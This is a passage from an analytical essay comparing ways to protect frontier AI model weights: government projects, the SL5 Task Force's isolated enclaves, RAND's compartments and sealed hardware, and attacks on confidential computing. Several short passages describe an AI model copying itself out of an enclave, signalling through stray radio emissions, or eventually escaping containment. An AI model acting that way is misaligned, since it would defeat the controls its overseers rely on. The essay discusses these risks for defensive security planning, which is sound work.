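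Harris and Harris agree that a national project would prompt China to speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American one. Everyone they asked agreed that the project's energy use would give it away, so the United States could not hide it as it once hid Los Alamos. They even want the project to include offensive operations against rival programmes from the start. They answer critics that China is already racing and spying, and that no security professional they spoke to took cooperation seriously. But people whose job is to counter China are a poor sample for judging whether a deal with China is possible.

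The objection is strongest against the offensive operations and weakest against guarding the weights, which a company can do as ordinary good practice and which limits who can get hold of a dangerous model. It is harder to resolve the disagreement over what a government would do with a secure lead. Aschenbrenner hopes it would spend some of the time on safety. His critics doubt that a government that believes its survival is at stake would choose to slow down, and a handful of Cold War cases cannot settle the question.

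### Who would be in charge

Besides preventing theft, Aschenbrenner wants the government involved because he thinks no chief executive should have sole command of a technology with such military power. Harris and Harris share this worry but think it applies to a government project too, because tight security keeps the number of people in control small. They suggest limiting the government's role to overall supervision and close monitoring of security, AI control and the chain of command. Private investors would have to supply much of the money, since large cloud companies were expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the US government's discretionary budget.

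A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, gives some idea of how sharing control with the government might go. The government had been using Anthropic's Claude model on classified networks and at national laboratories, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February that the company accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and in March the department ordered its products removed within 180 days.

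Anthropic said in a court filing, reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), that it could not see, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. By that account, whoever runs a closed facility controls the model day to day, and the developer keeps only the limits it wrote into the contract or trained into the model.

The government treated those limits as a danger in themselves. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and found ample support for the department's view that this was a national security risk. Law360 reported that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for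 refusing Pentagon demands. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

The dispute was about how the military may use a finished model, so it offers no evidence on whether a state or a company guards weights better. It does count against Aschenbrenner's expectation that companies would join a national effort more or less voluntarily. Anthropic and the department could still end their relationship, and Anthropic offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company whose researchers, computers and weights were all inside government facilities would find it much harder to leave. According to The Deep View, Hegseth had also threatened to make Anthropic adapt its models under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.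 A company considering a move into government facilities would therefore do well to settle who decides on permitted uses before it moves, while it can still refuse.

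## The case for isolating only the weights and the most sensitive research

A company could put its weights behind the tightest barrier and let researchers do most of their work in a less restricted network around it, rather than send its whole research programme to a remote site. The most detailed plan of this kind is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which the SL5 Task Force published as a preliminary draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. The task force updated the web edition in June but kept the same version number.

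The task force had practical reasons to avoid a complete move. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that dividing up information as strictly as US government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Like others, Thiergart saw problems with slow government clearances and remote sites, but still wanted protection against top-priority state operations. Tiered isolation is meant to provide that protection with fewer of these drawbacks, and it works only if a company can separate work that needs the weights from work that doesn't.

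### Who wrote the draft and what it covers

Six members of the task force wrote the draft, including the task force's two leaders, Thiergart and Philip Reiner. They drew on a technical group of about 100 people and an executive group from AI companies, government, data centres and chip makers. The people they thank include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, a former security chief of Google DeepMind, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The task force says these people do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft. The draft therefore reflects advice from people who might have to carry out its recommendations, but it doesn't commit their companies to anything.

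The task force mainly has in mind a company that is close to automating AI research. It expects a model at that stage to be worth more for research inside the company than for the answers the company could sell, so the secure network in the draft has no public services. The draft offers little help to a company that also wants to sell access to its strongest model. RAND is similarly cautious about its own design for SL5 sites that run finished models, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

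The draft protects "covered models", meaning models that pass a capability threshold set by the company. It also covers the research and software that would help a rival build such models, the data that goes into them (which an attacker could poison) and their answers (which an attacker could use to train an imitation).

The task force wrote its requirements as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures that many high-security organisations already follow. This draft covers only what a company must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The task force says a company would also need most of the measures in existing high-security standards, so it treats isolation as necessary for SL5 but far from sufficient. The draft reports no test of the complete design, so the design rests on expert judgement, as RAND's levels do.

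### From the outside world to the weights

Anything from outside, including training data, software and images, first enters a *staging area* physically separate from the company's internal systems. Automated tools check it for hostile content, such as training examples that would give a model a hidden flaw. Whatever they flag goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. The task force admits that the best available tools can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker, and it isn't sure that better ones will be developed. A poisoned file that gets through could sabotage research or corrupt a model, but an attacker trying to steal the weights would still have to get them out through the remaining layers.

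Material that passes goes into the *SL5 network*, where staff develop models and use them for the company's own work. This network has no connection to any outside network, but it can span several data centres and offices, such as one in San Francisco in the task force's example. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

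This air gap separates the SL5 network from other networks, but the links between sites still run through places the company doesn't control, where a state could tap or attack them. The task force lists as an open question whether long-distance links can ever be secure enough against a state, even with several encryption devices in series.

The SL5 network contains one or more *weight enclaves*, which hold the covered models and the machines that read their weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single building and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Only programs that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so even an undetected intruder who has beaten every other defence can't extract the weights quickly.

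The task force does not say how low the cap should be, leaving each company to set it according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The cap also depends on the draft's stated assumption that a covered model is much larger than the answers the company needs to get out of the enclave. If thousands of AI agents start producing research around the clock, their useful output will grow, and the company will be under pressure to raise the cap. The task force says a company would need other controls if the assumption failed.

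The same cap would slow an AI model that tried to copy itself out. The task force counts such a model as a kind of insider threat, although this version has no measures specifically for it. Thiergart thinks that no design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely and that strong containment would only delay its escape.

The draft calls the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", which is confusing because it also allows code in and lets the rest of the SL5 network query the models inside. Each enclave has a narrow, controlled link to the surrounding network, which has no link to the outside world. This resembles the SL4 protected setup in RAND's 2024 report, with its managed connection and capped output, placed inside a completely isolated network. A remote thief would have to get the weights past the output cap and then out of the isolated network. This is stronger than either barrier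 alone, provided that no single flaw or corrupt employee can defeat both.

### Following one experiment through the system

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a new training method makes a covered model better at mathematics. The researcher works at a wired computer on the SL5 network, in a shielded office with no phones. The experiment needs a public collection of maths problems, which arrives through the staging area.

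The researcher asks the covered model to help design the experiment. The question goes into the enclave through the narrow interface, the model runs there, and the answer comes back over the capped link. To save capacity, software in the enclave can strip out the model's intermediate reasoning and send only the final answer. Or the covered model can send a short plan for a less capable model outside the enclave to carry out.

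The experiment runs outside the enclave on a confined machine with few privileges, perhaps using a small model. Its code does not need a full human review first. An AI agent could go through the same steps many times a day without a researcher, and the task force treats this as one of the main uses of the SL5 network. Faulty or malicious code should damage only the confined machine, and it never has direct access to the weights.

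If the results look promising, the researcher will want to try the method on the covered model. This changes the model's weights, so the code has to go into the enclave. The company tests and signs the code before loading it. Nobody may write or change code interactively inside the enclave, which slows research. The enclave then sends out test scores, while the altered weights stay inside.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, go through the same process when they need a covered model's weights. Recording a large model's internal activity can produce far more data than the cap allows out, so it is better to send the analysis program into the enclave and bring out a summary. Researchers who can answer the same question with a smaller, lower-risk model can work outside the enclave without the review.

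Training, fine-tuning and running a covered model all happen inside the enclave, along with any interpretability work that reads its weights. Outside it, researchers can plan experiments, write code, test ideas on lower-risk models and study the results. They could therefore spend most of their day outside the enclave, even though much of the company's computing happens inside it. The enclave has little software and few connections, but its machines might fill a data centre.

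The arrangement relies heavily on reviewing code before it enters. A hostile program that passed review could hide pieces of the weights in its results, and then only the cap and other monitoring would limit the loss. The task force also warns about programs that are harmless one at a time but leak data when an attacker runs them in a particular order. Today's AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. The chip could refuse any sequence the company has not approved, or the company could allow only larger blocks of operations it has checked as a whole. The task force considers both ideas promising but isn't sure either will work for training and interpretability.

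### Where the researchers sit

The draft requires any machine that can reach protected information over the network to be in a "Red Zone", a term borrowed from SCIFs. A Red Zone resembles a SCIF, with radio shielding and soundproofing. It cannot have windows unless safety rules require them. People enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is out in the open, or 15 if it is in approved locked containers. Racks in the weight enclaves need extra shielding that cuts the power of escaping radio signals to a ten-billionth, partly because the task force thinks an advanced AI model might learn to send messages through them.

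The company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the building. The task force asks whether this gives any real assurance compared with a government inspection. The worry is fair, since the certifier works for the company that wants to start using the building.

The task force asks companies to follow only "an applicable subset" of the SCIF rules, depending on which threats matter most to them. A company worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys could follow a different subset from one that also fears sabotage, runaway AI systems or theft of algorithmic secrets. This supports the view that a full SCIF protects a good deal besides weights. However, the draft does not list which rules a company could drop, and its general description of a Red Zone includes soundproofing, which protects conversations but does little to protect a file of weights.

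The building rules also undo some of the separation that the network design creates. Researchers who never touch the weights must still be in a Red Zone to use the SL5 network. Only staff with the highest of five sensitivity ratings, meant for custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Read literally, these rules would require an ordinary researcher to have either a custodian's rating or an escort all day.

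That is closer to Aschenbrenner's plan to put all research staff in SCIFs than one would expect from the idea of isolating only the weights. The main differences are that the secure office could be in San Francisco and that people inside it could run experimental code freely. The task force may not have meant the escort rule to cover every research office, and a later version could easily relax it. For now, the draft does more to ease limits on how a company's researchers run code than on where they work.

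The rule for cables has a similar problem. All enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone must run through a hardened or alarmed conduit, even if it is encrypted, whereas the ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. A company could do this between neighbouring buildings, but hardly between an office in San Francisco and a data centre in another state. The draft's overview mentions these conduits for "nearby connections", but the detailed rule has no limit on distance.

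### Building now and switching on later

The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to (the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, gives a range of three to six months). It is not asking them to work this way today. A company would put up the buildings, order suitable chips and set up its vetting early, then keep working much as before until it had a model that needed the protection.

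The preparation has to start early because chip makers, for example, must build in security features before manufacturing begins. A customer who asks for them later will have to wait for the next generation of chips. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for part of their memory protection, and commercial chip makers do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks.

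*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an essay for the security chiefs of AI companies, also argues for starting early. A company that waits until security is critical will have to force its engineers to use whatever it can put together quickly, which would hurt productivity much more. The essay suggests experimenting with a new office for employees who like working from home. Volunteers there could find out which tools an isolated network lacks while mistakes still do little harm.

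This approach answers part of Aschenbrenner's case for acting immediately. A company with the buildings and chips ready would not have to choose between stopping its research and letting China steal it, and would delay most of the slowdown in its research.

But waiting also helps a spy who is already inside. A company can't take back secrets that leaked before the switch, and moving an infected computer into the new network brings the attacker's software with it. The company must also recognise six months ahead that a model will need SL5, while competition gives it strong reason to put off the decision.

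The target date may also be too late. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and the design is meant for that use. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, AI will probably be able to automate research before anyone reaches SL5. If so, the first models that most need an enclave would spend some time outside one.

### Algorithmic secrets and RAND's compartments

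The output cap on an enclave works because weights are so large. A secret that fits in a sentence would pass under any cap that let the model answer questions. The SL5 network stops people from emailing secrets outside it, but they will still remember what they learned when they go home.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists in AI and security on this problem, half of them at a workshop in May 2025. The study lists 44 ways to steal algorithmic secrets, six of which are not in RAND's 2024 list for weights. They include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a secret out in conversation and learning it from a former employee. The specialists rated several methods, including using former employees and exploiting badly configured systems, as feasible even for amateurs because these methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

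RAND proposes dividing the secrets into compartments, so that no single person or computer holds them all. The study describes a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data at an AI company. Another team has a recipe that makes training much cheaper, and Chen needs to know how well it works with different mixes of data.

| RAND's level for secrets | How Chen gets an answer | What an attacker gets by taking over Chen's account or systems |
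|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the full recipe in the other team's files | The recipe and the other teams' secrets |
| 2 | Asks a manager, who gets a summary from the other team's leader | Chen's own team's work and the summary |
| 3 | Receives a cleaned-up summary through a channel that logs every transfer | The same, but repeated requests to other teams set off an alert |
| 4 | Receives a summary with a hidden personal mark after two people approve it | The same, even with control of all her team's servers, because the other team uses separate encryption keys |
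| 5 | Receives a summary on removable media, which two people bring from a separate building | The same, with no network path to the other team |

From the third level up, an attacker has to break into each compartment separately, and at the fifth level may have to recruit a new spy for each one. This separation also makes it harder for researchers to combine ideas from different teams, and at the fifth level Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe.

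The example also assumes that the other team can answer Chen's question without giving the secret away. That is plausible for a recipe with dozens of parts. But if the valuable discovery is that one mix of data works far better than the others, the summary Chen needs would reveal the whole discovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Their specialists thought that the attention mechanism, the idea behind today's language models, could have leaked through a chat at a party. Compartments therefore protect complicated methods better than they protect simple ideas, which include some of the most valuable ones.

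RAND and the task force also disagree about how much separation is worth having. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartments the central principle for protecting secrets, whereas Thiergart thinks that extreme compartments would burden AI companies too much. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has no rule for separating research teams, so one researcher recruited as a spy on the SL5 network might learn secrets from many teams. The draft therefore protects weights much better than secrets, and a company that wanted to protect both would have to add something like RAND's compartments and accept slower research.

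A company doesn't have to protect its weights and its research secrets equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its secrets, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. That choice makes sense against a thief who wants a working model at once, but it is riskier against a state with plenty of chips and engineers, which could use a stolen method to improve successive generations of models.

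### Deciding what belongs in the top tier

The main weakness of tiered isolation is that someone has to decide what goes in the enclave. Under the draft, the company sets its own threshold for covered models. Isolating each model above the threshold slows the company's research and raises its building costs, so it has a reason to set the threshold high. The draft doesn't suggest a threshold or require an outsider to check the company's choice.

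Even an honest company could misjudge which models belong in the enclave, because a model's abilities can change after training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that methods applied to a finished model can produce large jumps in ability at little cost. A company might reasonably leave a model outside the enclave, then find a technique a few months later that makes it as capable as the ones inside. A thief who had already taken the weights would need only the technique. A sensible rule would be to classify a model by what the company thinks it could become, with some margin for error, though that would put more models in the enclave and reduce the advantage of tiered isolation.

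Algorithmic secrets are even harder to classify, because a company has to guess how long each will stay useful. Some give an advantage for only a few weeks before a rival discovers them, while others last for years. If the company marks everything as top secret, researchers will struggle to work and may start ignoring the labels. But marking too little will protect the weights while leaving the knowledge needed to build their successors outside the enclave.

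### Keeping copies inside

A company also has to keep every copy of the weights inside the enclave. During training, it regularly saves the unfinished model as a checkpoint so that a crash doesn't erase weeks of work. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out. The study compared widely used security standards with the needs of AI training sites and concluded that the standards don't cover checkpoints well enough. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system, with strong controls on who can read or change it.

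The SL5 draft builds on one of the standards in that comparison, NIST SP 800-53, and adds no rule for checkpoints. It would protect them only if the company counted unfinished models as covered. Since a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the final model, the company would do best to decide this before training starts and keep the whole run inside the enclave.

Staff can also carry copies between enclaves. The draft requires encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the capped link, and such a transfer could include a full set of weights. RAND's 2024 rules for an isolated network are much stricter, allowing no more than a hundredth of the weights on one disc. The draft does require two people to approve privileged operations. Each company defines these operations, with an emphasis on covered models and their keys. At least one custodian must also take part in any operation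 on weights. But a drive holding a whole model would be an attractive target for thieves, and its protection would depend on the encryption, the keys and the people carrying it.

Researchers can create a partial copy of a covered model without moving a file. Those on the SL5 network will collect large numbers of the model's answers and may use them to train smaller models for everyday work. A smaller model could have much of the original's capability and would be easier to steal. It would also be kept outside the enclave unless the company remembered to classify it.

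The outer boundary makes some of these mistakes less serious. A checkpoint or an imitation that ends up elsewhere on the SL5 network still has no network route to the outside, although an employee could carry it out on a drive. The boundary doesn't protect copies that were never on the network, so a company that switched to SL5 would have to track down every copy left on a researcher's laptop.

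## The case for sealed hardware with a narrow outside connection

The enclave in the SL5 Task Force's draft accepts requests only from the company's own isolated network. A company that serves customers needs a design that also accepts requests from outside, and some security researchers think one is possible. They argue that a connection is dangerous only if somebody can use it to read the weights. If the hardware has no operation that reads them out, an intruder or a corrupt administrator, much like a customer, can query the model but can't copy its weights.

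### How an HSM protects a signing key

Software makers and banks use digital signatures to show that an update or a payment order is genuine. Anyone who has the secret signing key can forge them, so the owner keeps the key in an HSM. A typical device works like this:

1. The HSM generates the key internally, so no person ever sees it.
2. A program that needs a signature sends the HSM a short fingerprint of the document, along with its own credentials.
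3. The HSM checks that the program has permission. For an important key, it may also wait for two people to approve.
4. It computes the signature internally and returns only the signature.
5. If its sensors detect someone drilling into the case or interfering with the power supply, it erases the key.

An intruder who takes over the bank's server can still request fraudulent signatures, which may do a lot of damage. But the forgeries stop once the bank disconnects the server, because the key never left the device. If model weights were protected the same way, an intruder could misuse the model until the operator disconnected the server, but would not have a copy of the weights to use afterward.

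AI companies can already use HSMs in a more limited way. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from the NSA and partner agencies, recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the encryption keys in an HSM, so that a stolen disk is useless to the thief. Encryption protects a running model much less, because the chips need the weights in readable form, and on an ordinary server a skilled intruder can reach them in memory. To protect weights in use, the device that holds the key must also run the model.

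### From a key to a model

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls such a device a secure weight module. The proposal develops the sealed device in option B of RAND's 2024 report. Nevo worked on both, so the 2026 proposal is not independent support for the 2024 one.

The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, so an intruder could not run a program on it. The company would write the weights once into one area of memory. A second area would hold the questions, intermediate results and answers. Fixed circuits between the two would let the results of calculations, but not the weights, reach the second area. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip performed an invalid operation.

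Gekker and colleagues think the main advantage is simplicity. Even the best-protected servers now on sale depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A single-purpose chip is also a better candidate for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Such a proof is probably impractical for a commercial processor with billions of transistors.

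Still, a model is a much harder thing to seal up than a key:

| | HSM with a signing key | Device with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the secret | A few kilobytes at most | Up to terabytes, probably spread over many chips |
| Work per request | One short, fixed calculation | Many billions of operations for each word, on a leading AI chip |
| What comes out | A signature | Text of varying length that depends on the weights |
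| Evidence that the output doesn't reveal the secret | Decades of cryptographic research | No comparable research yet |
| Changes after installation | Few | New models, new firmware and security fixes |

The size and workload of a large AI model pose engineering problems for sealed hardware. Existing HSMs contain fairly simple chips, but a secure weight module would need what is effectively a complete AI processor, in a case that releases the processor's heat while still keeping probes out. A model too large for one case would have to be split across several, and the links carrying intermediate results between them would also need protection.

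The research problem Nevo raised concerns the module's output. To limit what the answers reveal about the weights, Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only a few likely words instead of the full list of probabilities, withholding the model's intermediate reasoning, adding small random errors and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. Some of these measures would make the service less useful. Even a module that leaked nothing directly would not prevent distillation.

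Updates are another weak point. If the owner can change how the module works after installation, a thief who gains control of the update process might add the export command that the designers left out. Gekker and colleagues therefore want the hardware itself to prevent export, whatever the software does. But a mistake in fixed hardware is also much harder to repair.

Nobody has built a complete module. In their mid-2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues report that leading firms estimate it would take 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against a state. Counting from then, it would be ready between early 2028 and mid-2030. A complete module also needs the special chip and the safe interface, and Gekker and colleagues expect it to take several years. A company that wants to be ready for SL5 by 2028 or 2029, as the SL5 Task Force proposes, can't count on having one.

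The agenda drew on interviews with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked the secure weight module eighth in importance among possible areas of work. Air gaps and SCIFs aren't in the top ten, but the ranking is weak evidence of their value because the exercise was meant to find areas where new work would help, and governments have known how to build both for decades.

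### Confidential computing on today's chips

A company that can't wait for a sealed module can buy confidential computing now, though it offers weaker protection. The technology was still immature on AI chips when RAND recommended it for SL4 in 2024, but major chip makers and cloud providers have since begun selling it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on one recent generation of Nvidia chips.

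Suppose an AI company wants to run its model on servers in someone else's data centre. The server's main processor first sets up a protected virtual machine, whose memory it encrypts with keys that the server's own operating system never has. The AI chip then starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts traffic between the main processor and the AI chip, and between AI chips if there are several.

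Before it sends any weights, the company uses *remote attestation* to verify that all this has happened on a machine it can't see. The main processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The AI chip also produces a signed report. The company checks both signatures, compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved, and only then releases the key that unlocks the weights. The server's administrators can switch the machine off, but they should not be able to read what is inside.

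Attestation shows only which code started on which kind of chip. The code may still have flaws, and someone may have attached equipment to the circuit board. Unlike the secure weight module, the protected region runs general-purpose software. If a bug in the approved program lets a caller read its memory, encryption doesn't help, because the bug is inside the protected region. Confidential computing is therefore better at keeping out the people who run the server than at making up for bad software.

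Confidential computing has a commercial advantage that an air gap lacks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a joint design for confidential inference, which runs a finished model in protected regions of the hardware, and the design covers the customer's data as well as the company's weights. Hospitals, banks and governments may want assurance that an AI company's staff can't read their questions, so the hardware that guards the weights can also help sell the service. Gekker and colleagues' interviewees ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and the sealed module eighth.

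This approach still has considerable gaps. Most current work covers only finished models, but training also involves valuable data and checkpoints. The industry has no common attestation format, so a company that uses chips from several makers must check each maker's chips differently. Security staff may also struggle to investigate an incident inside a region that the hardware stops them from inspecting.

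### Attacks on protected regions

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reported that they placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory, watched the encrypted traffic, and recovered secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest protected regions. These included the keys used for attestation, the check that software is running inside a protected region. An attacker with those keys can also defeat Nvidia's protection and run AI software outside any protected region and still have it pass the check.

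The damage can therefore spread beyond the server the attacker opened. A company that relies on attestation alone might accept a false report from a machine with no protection and send that machine the key to the weights. The company can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from machines it has registered. *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly adds an organisation's endorsement to the chip's evidence.

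*TEE Anchor* traces two 2025 attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to the same weakness. When the processors encrypt the same data in the same memory location, the result is always identical, so an observer can learn from the repetition. Fixing this requires new hardware. However, an earlier Intel design for consumer machines resisted this kind of attack because its encryption varied with every write, so the weakness is a design choice that future chips can avoid.

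Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to stop attacks that require physical access, as SecurityWeek also reported. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the cryptographer Schneier (2025) replied that physical access is "exactly the threat model" such products should address. According to an account he quotes, the equipment is cheap and the attack takes three minutes, but the attacker must also control the server's operating system.

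Who is right depends largely on who owns the data centre. If an AI company rents servers, the provider's staff can open any machine and already control its operating system, so Schneier's objection is decisive. A company with its own guarded data centre can make it hard for anyone to get near the memory, and *TEE Anchor* points out that tightly guarded sites resist these attacks better. Against an OC5 attacker, even that company has to worry about a bribed technician or a server altered before delivery. RAND's SL5 rules address these threats by forbidding anyone to work alone and requiring regular searches for planted devices.

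Attackers don't always need physical access to extract a chip's secrets. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts a root secret, which the processor uses to derive other keys. Guards and locked doors don't stop this kind of attack, but on an isolated network the attacker would first have to get the software in. The result concerns one older family of processors, so it doesn't show that every protected region has a similar flaw. Still, it's a reason to be careful about removing a network gap just because the chips behind it offer confidential computing.

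AI chips are exposed to some of these problems through the processors next to them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that in Nvidia's system, the protected virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the AI chip, and has full authority to configure the chip. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine is well placed to attack the model. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* points to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip controls access to its own memory and doesn't have to trust the main processor. Data would be encrypted whenever it enters or leaves the chip. The draft standard calls for commercial chips that work like this, with tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted during computation.

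Even so, confidential computing improves on an ordinary server. Researchers had shown that they could reconstruct models by listening to the traffic between chips, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that encrypting the traffic makes this harder. Against an attacker below OC5, or one who can't get into the building, that protection may well be enough.

### RAND's inference data centre

Another approach is to rely less on any single chip and make the whole data centre behave like a sealed device. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, RAND's August 2026 design for SL5 sites, takes this approach and uses three methods to keep the weights inside.

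The first is strict *partitioning*, which gives separate parts of the system separate jobs. A fault in the part that receives questions, for example, need not give an attacker access to the part that holds the weights. The second is the one-way *data diode*. A question-and-answer service can use two, one for incoming questions and one for outgoing answers, so that an intruder can't open an ordinary two-way session with a machine inside. An attacker might still disguise commands as a question or hide stolen data in an answer, so the site needs strict rules about what each link may carry.

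The third part is *formal methods*, which can prove that a circuit behaves correctly on every possible input, not only those tested. RAND wants such proofs for the rules that govern traffic between partitions and for other critical components, and it keeps their functions to a minimum so that the proofs stay manageable. Formal methods apply at every stage, from the initial concept to the circuits.

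However, a proof covers only the properties stated in its specification. Engineers might prove that only correctly formatted text of a limited length can leave the site, but that text could still contain hidden information about the weights. A proof about a circuit's logic also does not cover the circuit's radio emissions, or the possibility that the factory built a different circuit from the one in the drawings.

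RAND says companies and governments can build these sites today with proven technology, though in 2024 it considered SL5 not yet possible. The two positions probably differ because the new design does much less. Its software is fixed, its connections are limited and few people may enter, and RAND accepts that these restrictions make it unsuitable for general use. RAND also asks interested organisations to start on detailed design and prototypes, so its claim that the sites can be built today is about the available components. Nobody has yet shown that a complete site withstands an OC5 attack.

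The slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, March 2026) give some idea of how severe the restrictions might be. Comer and Young set out to protect an AI data centre from attack by a state. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps a data centre performs, and removed every step and feature it could do without. Comer works at RAND, and the choices closely match those in the August study, so the slides probably show an earlier stage of the same work.

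That left a custom-built site with fixed software and no networking. It would have few staff, allow in only approved physical supplies, and provide its service intermittently and with delays. Comer and Young also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". The lack of networking needn't contradict the August study's limited connections, because a one-way link that carries messages in one fixed format can work without ordinary network software.

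A service like this could suit an emergency agency that needs a model's analysis within the hour. It would work poorly for a company with millions of customers who expect answers in seconds, or for a team that updates its software every day.

The design is also more SCIF-like than the phrase "sealed hardware with an outside connection" suggests. RAND's SL5 benchmark already specifies SCIF-grade protection, and the new design adds tight limits on who may enter. It replaces a complete air gap with a few one-way links, and users can send questions to the model from elsewhere. The design supports the view that weights can be used to answer outside requests without a complete air gap, but not the view that they can be protected without a SCIF-like building.

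Several risks would remain. The site runs finished models, so the company must have trained the model somewhere else, and a thief may prefer to attack the copies there. Somebody also has to carry the weights in. Fixed software gives an intruder fewer openings, but the owner can't quickly repair any flaw in it. A back door in the AI chips could survive the partitioning around them, although it would still need a way to send data out. A user with permission to ask questions can still misuse the answers.

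### What the building still has to do

For now, sealed hardware still needs a guarded building around it. RAND noted in 2024 that even purpose-built security devices, such as hardware security modules (HSMs), can fail against a skilled state that gets hold of one. The state's specialists may drill into the case, dissolve the chip's packaging, freeze the memory or disturb the chip's timing to cause an error they can exploit. RAND called this difficult but possible. Getting through a sealed case takes time and risks damaging the device, and the delay gives guards a chance to notice that something is wrong.

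How much guarding a site needs should therefore depend on how long it takes to break into the device. If an attacker needs only three minutes with the memory slots, guards have to supervise everyone who touches a server. If the attacker needs several weeks in a laboratory, it may be enough to notice a missing device on the same day and respond before the attacker gets into it. A company could perhaps place its model on such a device in a customer's own building, a use that Gekker and colleagues have in mind for highly sensitive government work. Today's commercial chips are much closer to the three-minute case.

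Monitoring the building can also provide evidence that a chip can't. A chip's attestation report looks the same whether the server is in a vault or on an attacker's workbench. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes linking attestation to tamper-evident cameras and records of who entered, and letting outsiders check the result. Attestation combined with trustworthy records from the room would be much harder to fake, though an attacker would then have a reason to target the cameras too.

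Standards writers are working on both secure hardware and physical isolation. In its draft, the SL5 Task Force calls for chips that protect a model even under physical attack, but still puts them in shielded racks inside a Red Zone. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published an agenda for a July workshop on AI data centres that listed a talk on trusted execution environments and another on "AI705", an adaptation of the SCIF rules to work areas and stray signals at AI sites.

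If sealed modules become available and work as their designers hope, the copies of the weights inside them would no longer need a complete network gap. A company could then sell access to its best model without leaving the weights where an intruder could read them. Commercial confidential computing doesn't yet justify removing the gap against OC5, since researchers have broken it through both hardware and software. Companies will need the guarded building for longer, because the module must first withstand an attacker who has physical possession of it, and no device that can run a leading model has yet passed such a test.

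## The case that isolation is unnecessary or not worth its cost

People who doubt that AI companies should physically isolate their weights have different reasons. Some think a well-run connected network protects secrets better than physical isolation does. Others think nothing will stop a state that badly wants the weights, so a company would pay for isolation and still lose them. Still others think weights lose their value too quickly to justify the expense.

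### Checking every request

In January 2010, Google announced that attackers operating from China had broken into its corporate systems and stolen some of its intellectual property. The same campaign, called Operation Aurora, had targeted at least 20 other large companies. The attackers got in partly through a zero-day vulnerability in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Google, like most companies then, trusted computers inside its network more than computers outside it, so an intruder who took over one employee's machine could more easily reach the others.

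Google responded with a redesign called BeyondCorp, the best-known early example of *zero trust*. Under zero trust, a computer gets no special access for being on the company's network. When an engineer opens an internal tool, a gateway checks who the engineer is, whether the company manages the device and keeps it up to date, and whether the engineer needs the tool. The checks are the same in the office and in a café. Someone who hijacks a laptop can reach at most what its owner could, and every request leaves a record.

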